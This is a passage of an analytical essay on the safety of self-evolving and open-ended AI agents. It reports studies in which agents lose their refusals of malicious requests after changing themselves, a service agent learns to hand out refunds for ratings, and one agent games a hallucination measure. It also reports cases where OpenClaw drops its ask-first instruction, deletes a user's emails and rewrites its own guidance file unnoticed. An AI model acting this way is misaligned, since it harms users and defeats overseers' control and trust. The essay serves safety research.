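Sheth and colleagues propose that the overseer should change along with the system. Specialised oversight systems, possibly open-ended themselves, would evolve beside the main system and focus on judging its safety. They would learn to assess new classes of artifact and adjust their uncertainty thresholds as the search went on. Safety benchmarks would evolve too, becoming harder or changing their criteria as the system gained abilities. Red-teamers would attack the whole process instead of one fixed model, for example by building environments that encourage the system to produce unsafe artifacts.

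The paper proposes these ideas as research directions and reports no experiments on them. The repair of Llama 2-chat 7B gives them some support, because it was one round of such a process. The evaluators searched for failures, changed the model and searched again, and the second search found weaknesses that the fixed prompts had missed. Samvelyan and colleagues expect further rounds to make the model more robust, but they stopped after one. Their model also changed only between searches, when they retrained it, whereas an open-ended system would keep producing new artifacts during a search. The result therefore does not show that an overseer could keep pace with such a system.

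Another difficulty with the proposal is that an open-ended overseer would, by Sheth and colleagues' own argument, be unpredictable too, so somebody would have to keep checking that it still recognises harm. That may be easier than checking the main system, because an overseer only has to give verdicts and evaluators can keep it from doing anything else. But its verdicts could still drift without anyone noticing.

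The two systems could also interact badly. If the main system keeps only artifacts that the overseer approves, it will tend to collect whatever the overseer wrongly lets through. Samvelyan and colleagues faced a small version of this risk. They had their judge compare pairs of answers, partly because a search is more likely to exploit the faults of a judge that scores each answer. An overseer could instead reject everything unfamiliar. Hughes and colleagues warn that two systems, each open-ended on its own, might both stop being open-ended when they interact. The artifacts would then be easier to assess, but the system would no longer do what people built it for.

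Researchers could test whether an evolving overseer keeps up by running the program-evolving system for several months with two overseers, one frozen at the start and one updated every week. Human experts would examine a random sample of each week's programs, including those that both overseers had approved. If the frozen overseer missed a growing share of the harmful programs while the updated one missed a steady share, the result would support the proposal. If both shares grew, updating would only have delayed the problem. The experts' judgements would have to stay reliable throughout, which becomes harder to ensure as the programs become more complex.

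## Do test results expire sooner for systems that keep changing themselves?

A test result describes a system as it was when tested. If the system later rewrites its notes, tools or weights, the result may no longer apply, even if users keep asking the same questions. A self-evolving agent can therefore make its test results out of date without searching for novelty. To judge whether open-ended systems pose a distinct problem, evaluators need to know how much self-modification alone reduces the validity of test results.

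Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured how safely language-model agents behaved before and after they changed themselves. They use the word *misevolution* for self-change that leads to harm nobody intended. In their description, four parts of an agent can change: the weights of its language model M, its memory mem, its tools T and its workflow W, which is the series of steps it follows or the way several agents divide the work. After each task, an *evolution function* f turns the current parts into new ones:

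θ′ = f(θ, τ, r), where θ = (M, mem, T, W).

Here τ is the record of what the agent did and r is the feedback it received. The designer tries to choose f to maximize the total Σ u(τᵢ, rᵢ) over a series of tasks, where u usually measures how well the agent performed. When it does, the total has no term for safety or novelty.

### Training on self-made tasks

In the Absolute-Zero method, a language model sets itself coding problems, solves them and learns from the results, without any outside data. Shao and colleagues compared four models trained this way with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell for all four. For the smaller of the two base models, it fell from 64.0 to 59.5 percent. A drop of that size on 400 requests could be partly due to chance, but scores fell in all 14 comparisons the study reports for these models,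 including four on a test with more than 21,000 requests.

The largest changes were in how the two coding models responded to requests for malicious software. The smaller model refused 31.3 percent of these requests (about 50 of 160) before the training and 0.6 percent (about 1 of 160) afterwards. The problems the models had set themselves contained nothing openly harmful, so an evaluator who read them would probably have found little to object to.

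SEAgent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, plans its own lessons around its recent failures. In a test with 140 cases, the share in which it completed an unsafe action rose from 39.5 to 55.3 percent. The share rose from 18.2 to 71.4 percent on phishing websites but fell from 44.4 to 12.5 percent on tasks involving CAPTCHAs. The figures for single categories are very uncertain because the 140 cases were split across ten categories.

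### Learning from experience

The most striking result comes from SE-Agent, a different, similarly named system that writes code. Its language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, stayed the same throughout. SE-Agent worked on 50 ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The researchers then gave it 160 requests for malicious programs, once without these notes and once with them. It refused 99.4 percent of the requests without the notes and 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests it fulfilled rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent.

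The number of refused requests fell from 159 to 87, and successful attacks rose from 1 to 33. The other 40 answers were neither, which the scoring scale allows because an agent may respond with incomplete or irrelevant code.

But the two tests also differed in their instructions. Both described the agent as a helpful coding assistant, but the version with the notes also told it to learn from earlier successes and use them to complete the current task, which may itself have made it less willing to refuse. When the researchers added that the notes were only for reference and that the agent had to decide for itself, the refusal rate recovered to 66.9 percent, reversing more than a quarter of the drop. A better control would keep the instructions the same and replace the notes with irrelevant text of the same length.

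Shao and colleagues did run a control without memory in another experiment. This one used the memory system of AgentNet, a framework for groups of agents. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Before each request, the agent saw records of three past successes and three past failures. In more than 60 percent of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had scored well before but harmed the user or the business. In one case, a medical agent reassured a person with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Without the records, none of the seven models acted unsafely in any case.

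This control is strong evidence that the records caused the harm. But the researchers wrote the records themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how often an agent would collect equally misleading ones on its own.

To see how records build up, the team had a simulated customer interact with a service agent for 100 rounds and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable at first, then collapsed at round 60. Shortly before that, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

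The study includes instructions for a simulated customer who gives a sales agent a high score only if the agent lies about a drone. Feedback like that would probably make most learners less honest, so these simulations are better evidence that agents can become less honest than of how often they would with real customers.

### New tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of tasks for their experiments on tools. In one pair, the agent first unpacks a harmless archive and may save the program it wrote to do this as a tool. It then has to unpack another archive, which might contain a file path designed to reach outside the intended folder. Across eight language models, an average of 65.5 percent of the second tasks in the 25 pairs went wrong, either because the saved tool was vulnerable or because the agent used a sound tool without making a necessary check.

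Agents can also adopt tools that other people have written. The researchers made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight public software projects, then asked six models to turn the samples into tools. The most cautious model refused 27 samples, or 7.28 percent. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69.0 percent.

Neither experiment compares an agent with an earlier version of itself. A model that saves vulnerable tools may write equally vulnerable code before it has saved any, and one that overlooks hidden malicious code would presumably have overlooked it from the start. The experiments show how a changing agent can pick up unsafe code, but not that the agent became less safe over time.

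The experiment on workflows does include that comparison. A program called AFlow searched for better ways to combine calls to one language model, guided by scores on coding problems. After 20 rounds, it arrived at a workflow that makes three separate attempts at each problem and then selects an answer. Refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. Although nothing about the workflow looks dangerous, its selection step can favour the more detailed answer, and a working malicious program is more detailed than a harmless imitation.

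If the model refuses each attempt independently with a probability of 0.363, and the workflow returns a refusal only when all three attempts are refusals, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8 percent. This is close to the measured 5.6 percent, though the match may be partly luck because the attempts were probably not fully independent. Still, an evaluator who knew the old refusal rate and looked at the new workflow could have predicted a large drop without sending it any harmful requests.

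### How long does a result last?

Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They gave an Absolute-Zero model extra safety training, prompted SE-Agent to treat its notes as reference material, and prompted AFlow's selection step to consider safety. Each remedy helped, but none restored the original level of safety.

| What changed | What the test measured | Before | After | With the remedy |
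|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (Absolute-Zero, smaller base model) | Safe answers | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Safety also declined at different speeds. It fell gradually in the two models that the team trained with Absolute-Zero for 200 steps and tested every ten steps, but the service agent's safety collapsed after one misleading success.

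If a system's safety declines gradually, an evaluator can set an expiry date for its certificate. Suppose the system must give safe answers to at least 90 percent of harmful requests. If its rate starts at 98 percent and falls by about one point a week, the evaluator can estimate after a few weeks that the certificate should last about eight weeks in all. But if the rate stays at 98 percent for ten weeks and then falls to 50 percent after a single conversation, the evaluator can't predict the drop from the earlier tests.

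In such a case, it makes more sense for a certificate to lapse when the agent changes than on a fixed date. Shao and colleagues recommend testing every self-made change for safety before the agent starts using it, and keeping earlier versions so that operators can restore them. This is practical for an agent that adopts a new workflow once a month, but much harder for one that adds to its memory after every conversation. At 1,000 conversations a day, repeating a test of 160 requests each time would mean 160,000 test requests a day. Testing once a day would take only 160 requests, but up to 1,000 conversations could take place before anyone noticed a collapse.

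A chatbot can also change when its developer retrains it, but the developer knows when this happens and can test the new version before releasing it. A self-evolving agent may change between serving one customer and the next, so its test results can expire sooner, and it may be harder to tell when they have.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that they left out other possible harms, such as wasted resources and stronger social biases, and that the field needs larger tests in realistic settings. They offer only hypotheses about the causes. Safety training may be shallow and easily undone, agents may rely too much on unchecked information and their own past, and repeated feedback may make them focus more on the goal and less on safety. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may differ for newer ones.

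### An agent that rewrites its own code

Systems that combine self-change with open-ended exploration already exist. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that begins with a single coding agent, made up of a language model with fixed weights and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and rewrites its code to include it. The system adds the resulting agent to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code, and discards it otherwise.

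An agent is more likely to become a parent if it has a high test score and less likely if it already has many offspring. As a simplified example, suppose an agent's weight in the draw is its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that solves 40 percent of the test problems and has three offspring has a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 20 percent and has none has a weight of 0.20, so the lower-scoring agent is twice as likely to be picked. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent.

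This rule is milder than novelty search's. The system doesn't measure how much agents differ, so a near copy of an existing agent can join the archive if it works. The system favours branches it has rarely extended, but these don't necessarily lead to behaviour nobody has seen.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of a sample of problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20.0 percent for the original agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The agents had learned, for example, to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

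The gains matter for advance assessment because nobody had retrained the language model. Zhang and colleagues also tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search. It solved 19.0 percent of the problems inside the original agent and 59.5 percent inside the evolved one. An evaluator who used the lower figure to judge whether the model was below a capability threshold would have underestimated the share of problems it could solve by a factor of about three.

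The evolved agents' habit of making several attempts and picking the best resembles the AFlow workflow that produced so few refusals. Only tests on harmful requests would show whether it has the same effect in these agents. Zhang and colleagues ran the agents in isolation, monitored their changes and report no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour. But they warn that the process could amplify misalignment over the generations if its tests leave out properties such as safety. In a separate trial meant to reduce hallucinations, one agent gamed the measure instead of fixing the problem.

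### Separating novelty from self-change

The systems discussed so far differ both in whether they change their own machinery and in whether they explore for its own sake.

| | Works only toward task success | Also seeks novelty or rarely explored branches |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery stays fixed | Chatbot with fixed weights and no memory | Program-evolving system with a fixed language model |
| Machinery changes itself | SE-Agent, AgentNet's service agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |

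Shao and colleagues compared agents before and after they changed themselves. SE-Agent's notes came from ordinary software problems, the service agent pursued high ratings, and AFlow looked for workflows that solved more coding problems. As the study describes them, none was rewarded for novelty, so a drive for novelty is unlikely to explain why they became less safe. Their decline is evidence that self-change and accumulated experience can make test results out of date even without such a drive.

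The inference is weaker for agents that train on their own tasks. Absolute-Zero rewards a model for posing problems it can learn from, and AgentGen, another method in the study, deliberately varies the settings its agent practises in. Zhang and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* lists learning progress among the ideas behind early work on open-endedness. Some of the decline in these models might therefore come from the search for new problems, not just from the change in weights.

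To isolate the effect of novelty-seeking, an experiment has to vary it while self-change continues as before. Zhang and colleagues came close to this by removing the archive, so that the system always rewrote its latest working agent. It then made very little progress on SWE-bench. In another version, they kept the archive but always used the original agent to do the rewriting. This version improved early, but its gains soon tapered off.

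For findings about ability, the comparison gives some support to the view that open-ended systems are special. The agents' coding ability rose much further with exploration than without it over the same number of rounds, so a judgement about their ability would have gone out of date sooner.

But removing the archive affects more than exploration. An archive lets the system recover from a bad rewrite, which requires only a backup copy. It also lets the system build on agents that look unpromising. In the main run, new agents scored lower than their parents at rounds 4 and 56, but work along the same path later produced an agent that beat all its predecessors. The comparison doesn't show how much each benefit contributed.

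In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extended the system so that agents can also rewrite the procedure that creates new agents. The researchers also tested it on other tasks, including reviewing research papers and designing rewards for robots. Versions without self-improvement or without open-ended exploration again made little or no progress. The language model and the tests stayed fixed, as did the rule for picking parents in the main experiments. The researchers don't claim to have shown unlimited or accelerating improvement.

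Some of the improvements in *Hyperagents* gave the system a persistent memory, which shows that an agent that can edit its own code can give itself another way to change. An evaluator might certify an agent partly because it keeps no memory between tasks, but a later version could add one and become vulnerable to the kind of decline seen in SE-Agent.

These comparisons measure the agents' task performance, not how quickly safety results expire. Researchers could measure that by running the Darwin Gödel Machine with and without exploration in an isolated environment, and giving every tenth agent the same 160 requests for malicious software. If refusals fell faster with exploration, that would directly support the view that unassessable novelty is special to open-ended AI, but if they fell equally fast in both versions, exploration would add little to the effect of self-change.

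The researchers would have to compare agents with similar coding scores, because a weak agent may produce few successful attacks simply because it lacks skill. They would also need a version that rewards measured differences in behaviour, since the original doesn't. They could also compare other systems. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole lines of descent, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while running.

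### Does the comparison table fit today's agents?

In a table in *Position*, Sheth and colleagues compare ordinary with open-ended AI safety. They describe the ordinary case as having fixed or explicitly stated objectives, finite tasks, and one-time or periodic evaluation. That description fits a chatbot with fixed weights and no memory, but it fits the agents of 2026 much less well, including some that the paper itself discusses.

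One of these is OpenClaw, an agent program that people have connected to their email. In one reported case, when its working memory filled up, it discarded its instructions to ask before acting and began deleting a user's messages. In another, it set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file meant to guide its behaviour, and people noticed only two weeks later. Users can also install add-ons that let OpenClaw change its own settings, prompts and memory without asking.

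Sheth and colleagues draw these accounts from news reports and other online posts, which are weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. As described, neither incident involves a reward for novelty, but they show that a general-purpose agent can run for weeks and alter its own instructions. The email case also suggests that an agent can become less safe by losing an instruction from memory, as well as by gaining notes, as SE-Agent did.

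Most rows of the table therefore fail to separate open-ended systems from other agents that remember or change themselves.

| Row | What the table assigns to open-ended AI | Does it still mark a difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | No fixed objective | Only for a pure novelty search |
| Time span | Long, possibly unbounded | In degree |
| Predictability | Unpredictable because of continual novelty | Only if coverage falls faster than in other changing systems |
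| Evaluation | Continuous | No, agents that learn from experience need it too |
| Target of alignment | An evolving process | No, the same holds for any self-evolving agent |
| Shift away from familiar conditions | Caused by the system and unbounded | Yes, while new kinds remain to be found |
| Failures | Emergent misalignment, drifting values, cascading failures | No |
| Control | Constraints that adapt | No, a changing agent can outgrow fixed ones |
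| Traceability | Outcomes hard to reproduce or attribute | Not consistently |
| Resources | Long, speculative exploration | Often, but mainly as a matter of cost |

The row on objectives does not fit the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Sheth and colleagues cite as an example of open-ended methods in coding, because the system works toward a test score throughout. Its developers write that the tests would also have to evolve to free the system from a single objective, "as in true open-ended processes".

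The failures that the table lists for the two kinds of system also overlap. Emergent misalignment, listed under open-ended AI, is already known from fine-tuned general-purpose models. Reward hacking, listed under ordinary AI, appeared in the Darwin Gödel Machine's trial on hallucinations.

Exploration can make a system easier to trace. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records the ancestry of each agent in it, so an evaluator can look up which rewrite introduced a feature. A long-running agent that overwrites its own instructions may leave a poorer record. The archive doesn't guarantee, however, that a second run would produce the same agents.

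A more charitable reading of the table is that it contrasts open-ended AI with what conventional safety work typically assumes, which is how Sheth and colleagues introduce it. On this reading, the mismatch with the agents of 2026 supports their practical advice. If safety methods assume a system that stays the same, developers already need better methods for agents with memory, whether or not those agents are open-ended.

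Sheth and colleagues describe a continuum from static to open-ended systems and use "open-ended AI" for a "broader class" of systems, both of which fit this reading. Their broad use of the term makes their warnings relevant to more systems, but weaker as evidence that the search for novelty is the cause.

A single continuum also hides differences that affect the remedy. SE-Agent has a long memory but no reward for novelty, while the program-evolving system searches for novelty using a language model that never changes. If an operator deletes SE-Agent's notes and the instructions that came with them, the agent returns to the version that refused 99.4 percent of malicious requests, and the old test result applies again. Emptying the program-evolving system's archive would also return it to its starting point, but it would then start exploring again.

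The two kinds of system still differ in the row on the shift away from familiar conditions. A system that works toward task success can settle into a fixed behavior, as the service agent did with refunds, while a novelty search keeps looking for new ones. But self-changing systems don't always settle quickly. The models trained with Absolute-Zero, for example, drifted toward less safe answers over 200 steps.
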